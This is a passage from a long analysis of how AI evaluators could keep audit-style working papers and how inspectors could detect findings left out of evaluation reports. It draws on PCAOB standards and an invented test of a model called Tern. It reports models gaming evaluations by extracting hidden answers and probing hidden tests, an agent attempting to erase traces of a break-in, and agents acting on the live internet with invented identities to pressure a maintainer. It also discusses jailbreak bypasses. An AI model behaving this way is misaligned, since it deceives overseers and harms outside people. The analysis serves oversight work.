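Under paragraph .14 the auditor must keep the file for seven years from the date it lets the client use its report, or longer if the law requires. Evaluators have no special reason to copy that figure, since Tern will be obsolete long before then, but they do have to keep the file until someone inspects it. If inspectors visited evaluators only every three years, as the PCAOB may do with small audit firms, a retention period shorter than that would let evaluators discard some files before anyone inspected them. A longer period would also allow people to recheck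 old results that evaluators still use to show a trend.

Under paragraph .15, the auditor must finish its procedures and reviews before it releases the report, and should then assemble the complete and final file within 14 days. The limit was originally 45 days. For firms that issued audit reports for more than 100 public companies in 2024, the 14-day limit applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. For all other firms, it applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Hollin published on June 12, so it would assemble its file by June 26. An evaluator that works through recording software could probably do so the same day.

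Under paragraph .16, an auditor may not delete anything once the file is closed, but may add material with the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason. The PCAOB also warns that documentation written well after an audit is likely to be of lower quality, because memories fade and staff leave. Suppose that in August Hollin finds a bug in its scorer and three failures turn out to be successes. Under a similar rule for evaluators, it would add the new scores next to the old ones and explain the bug. An inspector could then see that Hollin had published 28% in good faith, and Hollin would find it hard to pretend it had known about the bug all along.

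### Why paragraph .08 matters most for omitted findings

Paragraph .08 of AS 1215 requires an auditor to keep both the evidence for its final conclusions and any information it has identified about significant findings or issues that is inconsistent with those conclusions or contradicts them. The auditor must also keep records of what it did in response and of any consultations about differences in professional judgement.

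The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not go that far. It requires only enough detail to support the conclusions. If Hollin kept no more than that, its file would contain 200 transcripts, the scorer's output, the notes on cheating and the calculation of 28%. An inspector could check every figure in the report against this file and find no mistakes, because Hollin would have removed the four-hour runs from both the report and the file.

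The other rules don't close this gap. Paragraph .16 protects the file only after it closes, so by itself it would allow Hollin to delete Ines's runs on June 13. The completion document, the summary that paragraph .13 requires, can help an inspector find the four-hour runs only if someone has kept them. Paragraph .12 would preserve Ines's objection to leaving out results, but the objection is much less useful without those results.

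Paragraph .08 applies to the audit file, not the audit report, so an auditor can keep evidence against its conclusion in the file and sign the opinion without mentioning it. Applying the same rule to AI evaluators would let an inspector compare the file with the report, but would not by itself make it a breach to leave such evidence out of the report.

Evaluators would need a stricter version in three places. The first is an exception that the PCAOB described in 2004. An auditor need not keep information that at first seemed to contradict its conclusion if the information proved wrong or incomplete and the auditor resolved the contradiction by getting complete and correct information. This is sensible for an invoice that seemed to be missing and turned up the next day. Hollin couldn't honestly use the exception for the four-hour runs, because it did no further work to resolve them. But Hollin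 itself would decide whether the exception applied to evidence it wanted to leave out. An evaluator should therefore keep every transcript and score, including those it has explained to its own satisfaction. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a sceptical inspector would most want to read the flagged runs that METR cleared.

Drafts need more protection too. Auditors generally don't have to keep superseded drafts of memoranda, or notes on them that reflect preliminary thinking, but they may not discard any document that contradicts the conclusions in the final file. This exception would protect Hollin's June 3 draft only if Hollin accepted that the paragraph on four-hour runs contradicted its conclusion. It would be simpler to require evaluators to keep each version they send to a developer, along with the developer's comments.

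Paragraph .08 applies to information "the auditor has identified", so it does not cover results nobody has noticed. Hollin's staff read 14 transcripts of the 66 successes and perhaps a few dozen others. If Tern had tried to erase the evidence of its break-in during run 143, and nobody had read that transcript, paragraph .08 would not cover the attempt. Keeping all the transcripts would preserve a record of it, and inspectors with software that reads transcripts might find what Hollin had missed.

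### Hollin's completion document

AS 1215 requires the auditor to list all significant findings or issues in an engagement completion document. The auditor can explain each one there or refer the reader to other parts of the file, as long as a reviewer can gain a thorough understanding of it. For a multinational audit the document can be long. Hollin's might fit on a page:

| Matter | What Hollin found and did | In the published report? |
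| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret file left on the starting machine | Tern used it in ten runs. Hollin scored them as failures, which lowered the result from 33% to 28%. Excluding the ten runs would give 56 of 190, or 29%. | Yes |
| Crashed runs | Hollin restarted eight runs, and six of the new attempts succeeded. Counting the eight crashes as failures would give 50 of 200, or 25%. | The restarts, but not the 25% |
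| Uncertainty | The 95% confidence interval is roughly 22% to 34%, so it includes the 30% threshold. It would probably be wider if Hollin allowed for the fact that each network was used five times. | Yes, without the remark about repeated networks |
| Four-hour runs | Tern succeeded in 9 of 20 runs, against 5 of 20 with the one-hour limit on the same networks. | No. Hollin cut the paragraph after Marlowe's comment on the June 3 draft. |
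| Disagreement | Ines thought the report should include the four-hour runs. Tomas decided against it because there were few runs and she had not chosen the networks at random. | No |

Each row would refer to the transcripts, notes and emails behind it.

Tomas's reasons are defensible. A difference between 9 and 5 successes out of 20 could easily be chance, and Ines had picked networks where she thought extra time would help. But a real attacker would not stop after an hour, and Hollin's conclusion depended on a figure only two percentage points below its threshold. If the four-hour result had held up across all 40 networks, Hollin would have had to report a serious risk. An inspector could learn all of this from the fourth and fifth rows, then check the rows against the transcripts.

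Paragraph .13 depends on the honesty of whoever writes the completion document. Hollin could leave out the fourth row. Its file would then contain 228 transcripts, but the completion document would account for only 208, a discrepancy that anyone who counted the transcripts could find.

### Hard cases

If working papers are the records of what an evaluator did, what it found and how it reached its conclusions, Hollin's 200 runs clearly count, but some other material is harder to classify.

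**Exploratory red-teaming.** In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave, often by hand and improvising as they go. Most attempts fail, and there is no planned list of runs to check the file against. The failed attempts still belong in the file, because red-teaming reports often rest on them. If testers report that they spent 40 hours trying to get help with a nerve agent and failed, a reader's confidence should depend on what they tried. The PCAOB does not require auditors to document each interim conclusion on the way to a final one, but failed attempts are part of the work the evaluator did. The practical solution is to have testers work only through an account that records every session, and write a line or two about the aim and result of each one. The file will still miss anything a tester tries outside that account, such as on her own phone.

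**Aborted runs.** A run that crashes still leaves a transcript up to the crash, and the reason for the crash can affect the result. *Handling Errors*, part of the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, warns that retries can shift results. If a bug mainly affects certain kinds of task, those tasks get more attempts and so may have a higher chance of success. Hollin's restarts may be an example, since Tern's own commands might have used up the memory. Hollin's file needs the eight crashed transcripts as well as the eight replacements.

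A developer could also end a whole evaluation early. If Marlowe had withdrawn Tern in the second week, Hollin might never have published anything. Under AS 1215, an auditor that can't complete an engagement should assemble the file within 14 days of the date work stopped and must keep it for seven years from that date. An evaluator's file on an abandoned test might be its most valuable, because the public would have no report to question and might not know the test had happened.

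**Chat messages.** The PCAOB's standard doesn't require auditors to record every conversation, but they should document an inquiry to the client's management when it is important to a particular procedure. A separate SEC rule covers more of an auditor's informal records, including what the SEC calls "desk files". It requires auditors to keep correspondence and other communications that they created, sent or received in connection with the audit, if these contain conclusions, opinions, analyses or financial data. The PCAOB explained that its own standard is meant to improve audits, while the SEC's rule is meant to preserve evidence for investigators.

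Someone looking for omitted findings needs roughly what the SEC's investigators need. If Ines wrote to Tomas in the team chat, "9 out of 20 with four hours, can we talk before the draft goes out?", Hollin should keep that message because it contains a result, but it needn't keep her message about lunch. Sorting messages by hand would take time and give Hollin a chance to leave out the embarrassing ones, so exporting the whole project channel seems better. Some staff who know an inspector may read the channel would certainly be less candid in it, or would make a phone call instead. That would hurt a small team that does most of its thinking in chat, and it makes the formal right to record a disagreement more important.

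Non-disclosure agreements often require the recipient to return or destroy confidential material when the work ends. If Marlowe's agreement with Hollin had such a clause and it covered transcripts, Hollin could not both comply with the contract and keep a proper file.

AS 1215 addresses a similar problem in audits that involve several firms. The office that signs the report needs access to the other firms' working papers but does not need to hold them. The PCAOB allowed this after people objected to the cost of shipping documents and to possible conflicts with foreign law. Before releasing the report, the signing office must still obtain certain items, including each firm's completion document and enough information about any significant findings that contradict the final conclusions. By analogy, Marlowe could store the transcripts and give Hollin access, while Hollin kept the completion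 document, the scores and a description of every contradictory result.

The analogy fails because the other audit firm also has to follow AS 1215, while Marlowe, the company whose model Hollin was testing, does not. Hollin could protect itself a little by keeping a cryptographic hash of each transcript, a short string computed from the file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. Hollin could then detect tampering, but it couldn't recover a transcript that Marlowe had lost. An access agreement that lets the evaluator keep its records for a set period under agreed security would be better. Where the evaluator has already had to delete something, the file should at least record what it was, when it was deleted and which clause required it, so that an inspector can tell a gap required by contract from a suspicious one.

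### What current guidance asks evaluators to keep

None of the main guidance on AI evaluation sets a period for keeping records. The closest is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It tells outside evaluators that summary statistics are not enough and that they should retain full logs, including the model's inputs and outputs, its interactions with the test environment, and the logs of any second model that graded the answers. They should also record the model version, the exact version of the code and the settings.

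Much of this matches what an inspector would want. The network asks evaluators to label each run by purpose, so that a reader can tell a debugging run from a final one. It also asks them to record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and the reasons for their final choice. If Hollin had followed this advice, the file would contain Ines's runs, labeled by purpose, and the reason Hollin chose one hour over four.

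However, the guidance is voluntary. No rule sets when the file closes or stops an evaluator from deleting logs a month later. The network wrote the guidance for automated tests, mostly of capabilities, that evaluators take from existing sources. The guidance does not cover red-teaming, tests of a model's inclination to behave in certain ways, or agentic evaluations, in which the model uses tools over many steps. The network did note that many of the practices also apply to agentic tests. Hollin's evaluation is agentic, and so is most of METR's work on time horizons. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the document as the network's first best-practice guidance and promises that future work will focus particularly on agents.

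*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion piece on disclosure written by the Canadian AI Safety Institute and published by Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. They should explain a test's purpose and method, the model's settings and the limits of the results, and declare any conflicts of interest. They should hold back dangerous data, jailbreak methods and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. The post distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies and developers. Evaluators may share more sensitive material with trusted bodies, including independent oversight bodies, under suitable controls. That is a helpful precedent for inspection, but the post doesn't say how long evaluators should keep the material they don't publish.

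STREAM is a standard for reporting dangerous capability tests, at first those concerning chemical and biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which drew on advice from 23 experts, sets out 28 criteria and gives a model report full, half or no credit on each. Several criteria concern findings that a report might omit. A report should give the number of runs and, if the evaluators used only some of the questions in a test, explain how they chose them. It should describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. It should also include the results of major safety-relevant variations in the test conditions, or state that there weren't any. McCaslin and colleagues justify this last criterion partly as a defence against cherry-picking.

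STREAM doesn't formally cover network security, but its developers think it would be fairly simple to extend. Under an extended version, Hollin would probably have had to publish the four-hour results or lose credit. It could also have falsely written that it ran no major variations and received at least half marks for the statement. A reader with only the report couldn't have known the statement was false. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests, and they limit it to what appears in a single document. They do allow a developer to withhold hazardous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then contributes a statement to the report. That body sees the details the developer gives it, whereas an inspector would choose which files to open.

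Software may influence what evaluators keep more than guidance does. Inspect automatically writes a log for every task it evaluates. According to Inspect's *Log Files*, a log includes the configuration, the overall results, any error, and the input, output, correct answer and score for each sample (its word for one item in a test). When someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original score along with the editor's name and reason. Each edit to a log's labels is added to a history. All this is very close to paragraph .16, and Hollin could use the editing function to change its ten cheating runs to failures without losing the original verdicts.

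Inspect also keeps a fair amount about failures. It writes a log when an error stops an evaluation, and an ordinary retry creates a new log instead of replacing the old one. If the whole program crashes, the unsaved results remain in a temporary database, but only for three days. Retries work differently for large batches of evaluations. Inspect's *eval sets* lists an option to keep failed logs after retries, which implies that the software removes them by default.

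Logs can take up several gigabytes, which is a reasonable excuse for discarding some of them, but a weaker one than it used to be. Inspect's developers report that newer versions produce files about ten times smaller for typical tests of AI agents. A bigger weakness is that the edit history covers only changes made through the editing functions, and the manual also explains how to load a log, change its contents directly and write it back to the same place. By default, Inspect saves logs in a folder inside the tester's working directory, where she can delete them. To meet paragraph .16, an evaluator would have to copy the logs somewhere its own staff could not alter them.

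## What counts as a finding left out of a report

Hollin's completion document, in the invented evaluation of Marlowe's model Tern, listed several matters that its report left out. One was Tern's record with a four-hour limit. Another was the 25% success rate that Hollin would have reported if it had counted the eight crashed runs as failures. Only the four-hour runs are an omitted finding, because only they meet all four of these conditions:

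- **Recorded.** The evaluator has the result in its working papers.
- **Material.** The result matters to a conclusion in the report.
- **Absent.** The published version does not contain the result.
- **Unexplained.** The published version gives no reason for leaving it out.

Without any one of them, the definition would take in cases that nobody should call an omission.

A result must be on record to count as a finding left out. If Ines, the analyst, had a hunch that Tern would do better with a whole day but never tried it, her hunch would not count, because Hollin can't publish it as a result and an inspector couldn't check it. A result logged by a program is on record, so the scorer's nine passes in the four-hour runs would count even if nobody had looked at them. An attempt by Tern to erase its traces would not count if nobody had read the transcript and no monitor had flagged it, because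 Hollin can't hold back what it doesn't know. An inspector who found the attempt would have found a weakness in Hollin's review.

Hollin's logs also show how many minutes Tern took in each successful run, and the report doesn't mention these times. If a result didn't have to be material to count as a finding, every evaluation report would omit hundreds of findings.

The ten runs in which Tern used the stray secret file were material, since re-scoring them took Hollin's result below its threshold. But Hollin described them in the report, so they were not left out. Much the same would be true if Hollin had described them in an appendix, where fewer people would look.

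Finally, suppose Tern had found an unknown flaw in widely used network software. Hollin leaves the flaw out but writes that it is withholding one vulnerability until the software's maker has fixed it. Readers know that something is missing and why, so this isn't an omitted finding either.

### Other gaps and faults in reports

If Hollin had written that Tern could not break into a bank, its conclusion would have been unsupported, because tests on 40 simulated company networks can't show that. Comparing the file with the report for missing results would not reveal the problem, because the evidence needed to support the conclusion would be missing from the file itself.

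If an evaluator never ran a test, it has no result to leave out of its report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol mainly for capabilities, not alignment, and explained that it considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss-of-control risk from current models. Readers may disagree with that choice, but they know about the gap. A gap that the evaluator doesn't mention can mislead readers as badly as an omitted result, but to find it an inspector would need to judge what the evaluator should have tested, which takes more expertise than comparing documents.

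Softened wording is closer to an omission. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, complain that public information rarely shows whether "negative findings were softened or withheld". If Hollin's draft had called Tern "a capable attacker" and the report had said it had "some offensive ability", but both had given the 28% figure, readers could still have judged Tern's ability for themselves. If Hollin had replaced the 28% with "a minority of runs", it would have left out a finding, because readers could not have told how close Tern came to the threshold.

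A run is invalid if something other than the model spoiled the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns, for example, that providers sometimes serve a degraded version of a model because of a configuration error. If Marlowe's server had cut Tern's inputs short for a day, Hollin could reasonably have thrown out that day's runs, though it should say so in the report. An evaluator may also call a result invalid because it is unwelcome, even without meaning to be dishonest. The network advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is sensible, but it leads evaluators to search hardest for faults when a result surprises them. An inspector could ask whether Hollin would have thrown out the same runs if Tern had done as expected, and whether it had evidence of the fault other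 than the scores.

Evaluators and developers also openly withhold results for security. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the GPT-5.6 models, describes its account of the safeguards as a public summary of an internal report and explains that the full version has details that might help attackers. It is hard for readers to check whether security is the real reason for an omission. SecureBio, which follows the AEF-1 standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum, also states whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions. It does not let developers redact results to hide unfavourable findings.

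METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which doesn't mark all of its redactions, is a borderline case. The missing details supported METR's key claims, and removing them made those claims look weaker than they were, so the redactions probably don't count as leaving out a finding.

### Evidence without a conclusion

A Part I.A deficiency, the PCAOB's most serious kind, is a conclusion without enough evidence, so the test for it would not catch a finding that an evaluator had evidence for but did not report. Hollin would pass an inspection that applied only this test, because it published that Tern had succeeded in 28% of 200 runs and had the transcripts of all 200.

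The PCAOB's test would work better if Hollin had made a broader claim. If Hollin had written that Tern could not reliably break into company networks, the four-hour runs would have been evidence against that conclusion, and an inspector might well have found the rest of the evidence insufficient. Hollin can avoid this criticism by writing narrowly, because "28% of 200 runs" is true whatever happened in the other 20. An inspector therefore needs a separate test for omissions, especially when a report is carefully worded.

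Auditors check accounts against records in two ways. Vouching means starting with an entry in the accounts and checking the records behind it. Tracing means starting with a record and checking that it appears in the accounts. At Larkfield, the kitchen appliance maker, an auditor could vouch a December sale by looking for the invoice and the shipping document, and she would discover if the sale had never happened. She could also trace a supplier's bill to the company's list of debts, and she would discover if Larkfield had left it out. She can't find a missing debt by vouching, however many entries she checks, because she picks the entries from the list that omits it.

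To vouch Hollin's report, an inspector starts from the 28% and finds the calculation, then the 56 successes, then the transcripts and the staff's notes on cheating, and all of these agree. To trace, the inspector picks transcripts from the file and checks what happened to each. Of the 228 transcripts, 200 went into the published figure, and the report mentions the eight that crashed. It neither counts nor mentions the other 20.

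Tracing transcripts is not always enough, because a finding can be a calculation across many runs. Suppose one of Hollin's notebooks showed that Tern had broken into 19 of the 40 networks, or 47.5%, at least once in five attempts. Evaluators call this kind of score "pass@k", where k is the number of attempts. The International Network says that the choice between pass@k and an average across attempts affects what a test measures, and it suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk. An attacker needs to get in only once, so some readers would care more about the 47.5% than the 28%. But both figures come from the same 200 runs, so every transcript would seem accounted for even if the report left out the 47.5%. The inspector would have to trace results from the notebooks and drafts too.

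An inspector who traces results from the working papers to the report will also find many that the evaluator was right not to publish. The International Network recommends adjusting prompts and settings on different test items from those used for the final result. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the reported test. An evaluator that followed this advice might have many more unpublished scores than published ones.

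Labels on the runs would help, but Hollin could label Ines's runs "development" after seeing the results. A plan written beforehand is better evidence. The network describes preregistration as best practice, by which it means approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work on the model begins.

### How much a result has to matter

US securities law treats a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it significantly changed the total mix of information available. Auditors usually turn this into a dollar amount before they start, often a percentage of profit. Dunmore Pratt might have chosen $2 million for Larkfield. The roughly $4 million implied by the four December errors would then have been material. The firm's later estimate of $500,000 would not have been, unless there was another reason to care, such as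 fraud.

An equivalent test for evaluations could define a result as material if there is a substantial likelihood that seeing it would change the view of the risk held by someone using the report to decide about the model's release, safeguards or regulation, or make them much less confident in that view. The test should also cover reassuring results, since an evaluator could exaggerate a danger by leaving them out.

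An auditor can add up small errors because they are all in dollars, but an evaluator can't add nine successful break-ins to one dangerous answer about a virus, so it can't set a single amount for the whole report. It can, however, write down in advance which results would change its conclusion, as Hollin did with its 30%. Similarly, under the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, a report should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability and what would falsify its conclusions. An inspector could then hold the evaluator to its own criteria.

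The evaluator's threshold can't be the whole test, though. Hollin defined its threshold as a share of runs, so the 47.5% of networks would have changed nothing under that rule. Some results also matter because of the kind of event involved. If a report states that a model never tried to sabotage its test, one recorded attempt is material.

By this test, the 25% figure in Hollin's file is immaterial, because it points the same way as the published 28%. The four-hour runs are harder to judge, because the difference could be chance. But Hollin's result is so close to its threshold that it wouldn't take much to make a reader less confident. The same 20 runs would hardly have mattered if the threshold had been 80%. Omitting them seems material to both methodical and casual readers. The weakness of the evidence is a reason to publish the runs with a caveat, which would have taken one sentence.

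### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol is a good real test of the definition, because METR published what a less careful evaluator might have left out. The model's cheating included extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer to one task, and packaging exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. The table gives METR's three time horizons with their confidence intervals, and the last column gives a judgement on what would have happened if METR had published only that row's figure.

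| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | If METR had published only this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counted as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | An omitted finding |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | An omitted finding and a very weak estimate |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given | An omitted finding and an unsupported conclusion |

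Reporting only the 11.3 hours would have been METR's most tempting choice and the easiest to defend, since METR would have been following its usual method. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, that figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and below Claude Mythos. Readers would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was unremarkable.

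METR could have added that it counted cheating as failure. That would have explained the 11.3 hours but not the absence of the other two figures, and readers wouldn't have known that the scoring rule changed the result by a factor of more than 20. For a model that seldom cheats, the other two figures would be close to the standard one, and METR could leave them out.

If METR had reported only the 270-hour figure, it would have made a claim its tests can't support. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. The 71-hour figure is not much better supported, because excluding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

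METR could also have published no time horizon and written that cheating had made the measurement useless. That report would have been less informative, but it wouldn't have left out a finding, because readers would have known why the number was missing.

METR's post does not give the model's cheating rate. This omission is probably immaterial, since readers already know that the model cheated enough to spoil the measurement. The post also mentions, but does not list, the OpenAI benchmark scores that METR relied on when it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so readers have to take those scores on trust.

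### A bypass that worked once in 500 attempts

Suppose Hollin also tried 500 prompts designed to get past Tern's safeguards, and one worked. If Hollin reports that it found no way past the safeguards, the success contradicts the report and is plainly material. If it reports that bypasses were rare, readers have roughly the right idea, and whether the omitted bypass is material depends on what an attacker could do with it.

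OpenAI worries more about universal bypasses, which work on many different requests, than about bypasses that work for a single task. It argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so the effort rises rapidly for an attacker who needs a new bypass for each turn. If an attack took 50 steps, each step needed a new bypass, and each attempt had a 1 in 500 chance of working, the attacker would need about 25,000 attempts on average, which would give the developer many opportunities to notice. An attacker with a universal bypass could reuse it at every step.

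Hollin should therefore have tried the successful prompt again, on the same request and on others. If it never worked a second time, a footnote would be enough. If it worked on most requests, leaving it out would be serious. If Hollin never retried it, it can't claim that the result was immaterial.

This reasoning is weaker where a single answer could do much of the damage. OpenAI similarly argues that an attacker would probably need repeated help with a biological weapon, but it calls this a hypothesis.

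### Private results and requested cuts

An evaluator may tell the developer or a government about a dangerous result but leave it out of the published report. If the report doesn't mention that a result was withheld, that result counts as an omitted finding, even though the people best placed to act on it know about it. Evaluators can easily avoid this, for example by including the kind of third-party statement that McCaslin and colleagues recommend. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

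In a few cases, even a sentence about the missing result might tell attackers where to look. The evaluator could write something vague instead, for example that it had shared further results with a government body. Readers would learn little from this, but they would know the report was incomplete. An inspector with access to the full results could confirm that the secrecy was justified.

When a developer asks for a cut, whether the evaluator leaves out a finding depends on what it removes. If Marlowe points out that the draft names the wrong version of Tern, the change is a correction. The names of Marlowe's servers are confidential and immaterial, so removing them at its request doesn't leave out a finding. Hollin did leave out a finding when it cut the paragraph on the four-hour runs, although Marlowe's objection to the small sample was reasonable and Tomas may have sincerely agreed with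 it.

None of the four conditions is about motive, so an inspector doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hide something. The term "omitted finding" should therefore not be an accusation of dishonesty, just as a deficiency in a PCAOB report is not a finding of misconduct.

The definition does not cover every omission that readers might regret. METR admitted in the *Frontier Risk Report* that it had sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim about a company. If the report included the results behind such a claim, METR left out only its opinion. Many readers might have found that opinion more useful than the results, but a rule against omitting opinions would require evaluators to publish every view that anyone on the team held. It seems better to treat omitted opinions as a separate problem.

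### When the developer summarises the evaluator's work

Many people will read about an outside evaluation only in the developer's system card. OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 system card on July 9, 2026, about two weeks after METR's post. The section on METR links to the post and is clearly labelled as OpenAI's own summary. OpenAI reported the unusually high rate of cheating and METR's view that the measurement was not robust, but left out all three time horizons. It added its own explanation, that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training for persistence.

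OpenAI's summary also leaves out METR's warning that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. But the selection wasn't simply flattering, since the summary also leaves out METR's view that the model's open and detectable misbehaviour was a reassuring sign about OpenAI's ability to catch catastrophic misalignment. METR had published all of this itself, so METR omitted nothing.

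Summaries matter more when the evaluator publishes no report of its own. The same system card includes OpenAI's accounts of tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, and some of the results are unwelcome. The institute has found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing so far, often within hours, and expects further testing to find similar ones. But a reader who has only the card can't know what else the evaluators found.

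If an evaluator approves a developer's summary as the public account of the evaluator's work, it seems fair to treat the summary as the published version and hold the evaluator responsible for omissions. Otherwise, the developer is responsible. An inspector who had read the evaluator's file could spot an omission in either case, but in the second she would be criticising an organisation she had no power to inspect. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

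## Whether an inspector could find the omission

Suppose a body like the PCAOB inspected AI evaluators, and Hollin was on its list. Hollin's report on Tern left out the 20 four-hour runs, and its file still contains them. An inspector would discover the omission only if five conditions held:

1. The finding left a record.
2. The evaluator kept the record.
3. The inspection body chose that engagement.
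4. The inspector noticed the finding in the file.
5. The inspector could judge that leaving it out was unjustified.

If any one of these conditions fails, the omission stays hidden. Some depend mostly on the inspection body's budget, and others on the evaluator's honesty.

### Making and keeping the record

An omitted finding has a record by definition, so the first condition may look too easy to meet, but in practice it is hard to test an AI model without leaving a record. Inspect and similar programs log every run whether or not the tester likes the result, whereas the junior auditor at Dunmore Pratt had to decide to type four errors into a spreadsheet. Ines would have had to make a special effort to test Tern without a transcript. If an evaluator did avoid recording a result, no inspector could show that the result had existed.

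People's opinions of a result are much easier to leave out of the file. If Ines and Tomas had agreed by phone that the four-hour runs looked alarming, the file would contain nine successes and no sign that anyone had worried about them.

The second condition is less certain to hold because the evaluator keeps its own file. A retention rule like AS 1215 forbids deletion but can't prevent it, and an evaluator willing to mislead its readers may also be willing to delete the evidence. But deletion is far riskier than omission. Tomas could defend cutting the paragraph because 20 runs is a small sample, though he could hardly defend erasing the runs. He would also have to remove them from the backups, the team chat and Ines's laptop, and he couldn't remove whatever Marlowe had logged. Most omissions are probably judgement calls like his, and the record of those would usually survive, but it would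 be unwise to rely on this when someone is concealing a result on purpose.

### Choosing the engagement

If evaluators publish 12 reports in a year and the inspectors open three of the files at random, a report with an omission has a 25% chance of having its file opened. The inspectors can't know beforehand which report omits something, so they might spend the year on three files whose reports omit nothing.

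Inspectors could improve on chance by looking for warning signs visible from outside. Hollin's result was two percentage points below its own threshold, so a small change could have altered the conclusion more easily than if the result had been 5% or 80%. Other signs are very short access to the model and a report that mentions no variations in the test conditions. Inspectors should still pick some files at random, so that an evaluator with an unremarkable report can't be sure of avoiding inspection. With as few as 12 reports, though, sampling may be unnecessary. The PCAOB reviewed over 900 engagements in 2024, so even a modest-sized body might be able to inspect every AI evaluation of a frontier model.

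A list of published reports would leave out evaluations that the developer cut short, so evaluators would have to register each engagement with the inspection body when they sign the access agreement.

### How many transcripts to read

Once an inspector has opened a file, she still has to notice the finding. Suppose the file has N transcripts, K of them show the finding, and she reads n at random. There are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Of these, C(N−K, n) contain none of the K transcripts that matter. The chance that she reads at least one of them is therefore

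1 − C(N−K, n) / C(N, n).

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides real numbers for the formula. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project by inventing several identities and using them to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

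AISI reported all this in August 2026. If it had published the test scores without mentioning the ten affected runs, an inspector who read ten transcripts at random would have had about a 41% chance of missing all of them. The table shows how that chance changes as the inspector reads more transcripts, and how much harder the search would be if only one run had gone wrong.

| Transcripts read, of 122 | Chance of missing all, if 10 runs are affected | Chance of missing it, if 1 run is affected |
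| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 41% | 92% |
| 20 | 15% | 84% |
| 30 | 5% | 75% |
| 40 | 2% | 67% |

An inspector can expect to find a problem that affects one run in 12 by reading 30 transcripts. If only one run is bad, the inspector would have to read 116 of the 122 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding it. The single-run case matters because one agent's sustained activity accounted for most of the 19 actions.

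She could do better by choosing which runs to read. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and nine of the ten affected ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 35 runs, one of them affected. If she had read ten transcripts from the Mythos 5 runs alone, she would have had about a 7% chance of missing the problem. She wouldn't have known to do that, but she might have read five transcripts from each model, which would have left about a 25% chance of missing it.

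All these figures assume that she would recognise the problem on the page and that she would read only transcripts. AISI found the problem another way. On July 28 its security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Only after that, AISI went through the full set of runs with automated scanning and expert reading. It is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

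An inspector of AISI's file would therefore have done better to start with the security alerts. If staff know about a result and leave it out, alerts, messages, drafts or an incident log will often contain some trace of it. Random reading is most useful for finding results that nobody noticed, which don't count as omitted findings.

Hollin's file illustrates the same point with a simpler check. An inspector who read ten of its 228 transcripts at random would miss all of Ines's runs about 39% of the time. If she counted the transcripts instead, she would see that 20 of them appear nowhere in the report.

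### Software that reads transcripts

Inspectors may be able to search all of an evaluator's transcripts with a language model instead of reading every one or taking a sample. Docent, built by the research lab Transluce, is a tool for doing this. A person writes a rubric, a set of instructions for deciding whether a transcript shows some behaviour. The model applies it to each transcript and can cite the passages that support its verdict. Inspect Scout is a similar tool, and Apollo Research sells one of its own. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a joint guide from AISI and its US counterpart, gives an example that uses Inspect Scout to search a set of hacking challenges for refusals, which make a model seem less capable than it is if the evaluator counts them as failures.

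The best available error rates come from Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They studied τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an imaginary airline. They manually checked its 50 tasks and judged 25 to be faulty, meaning that an agent could behave correctly and still fail. They then compared their results with the verdicts of two language models using Docent, and with an earlier check by people at Amazon.

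| Who checked | Tasks flagged | Share of flags that were right (precision) | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found (recall) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
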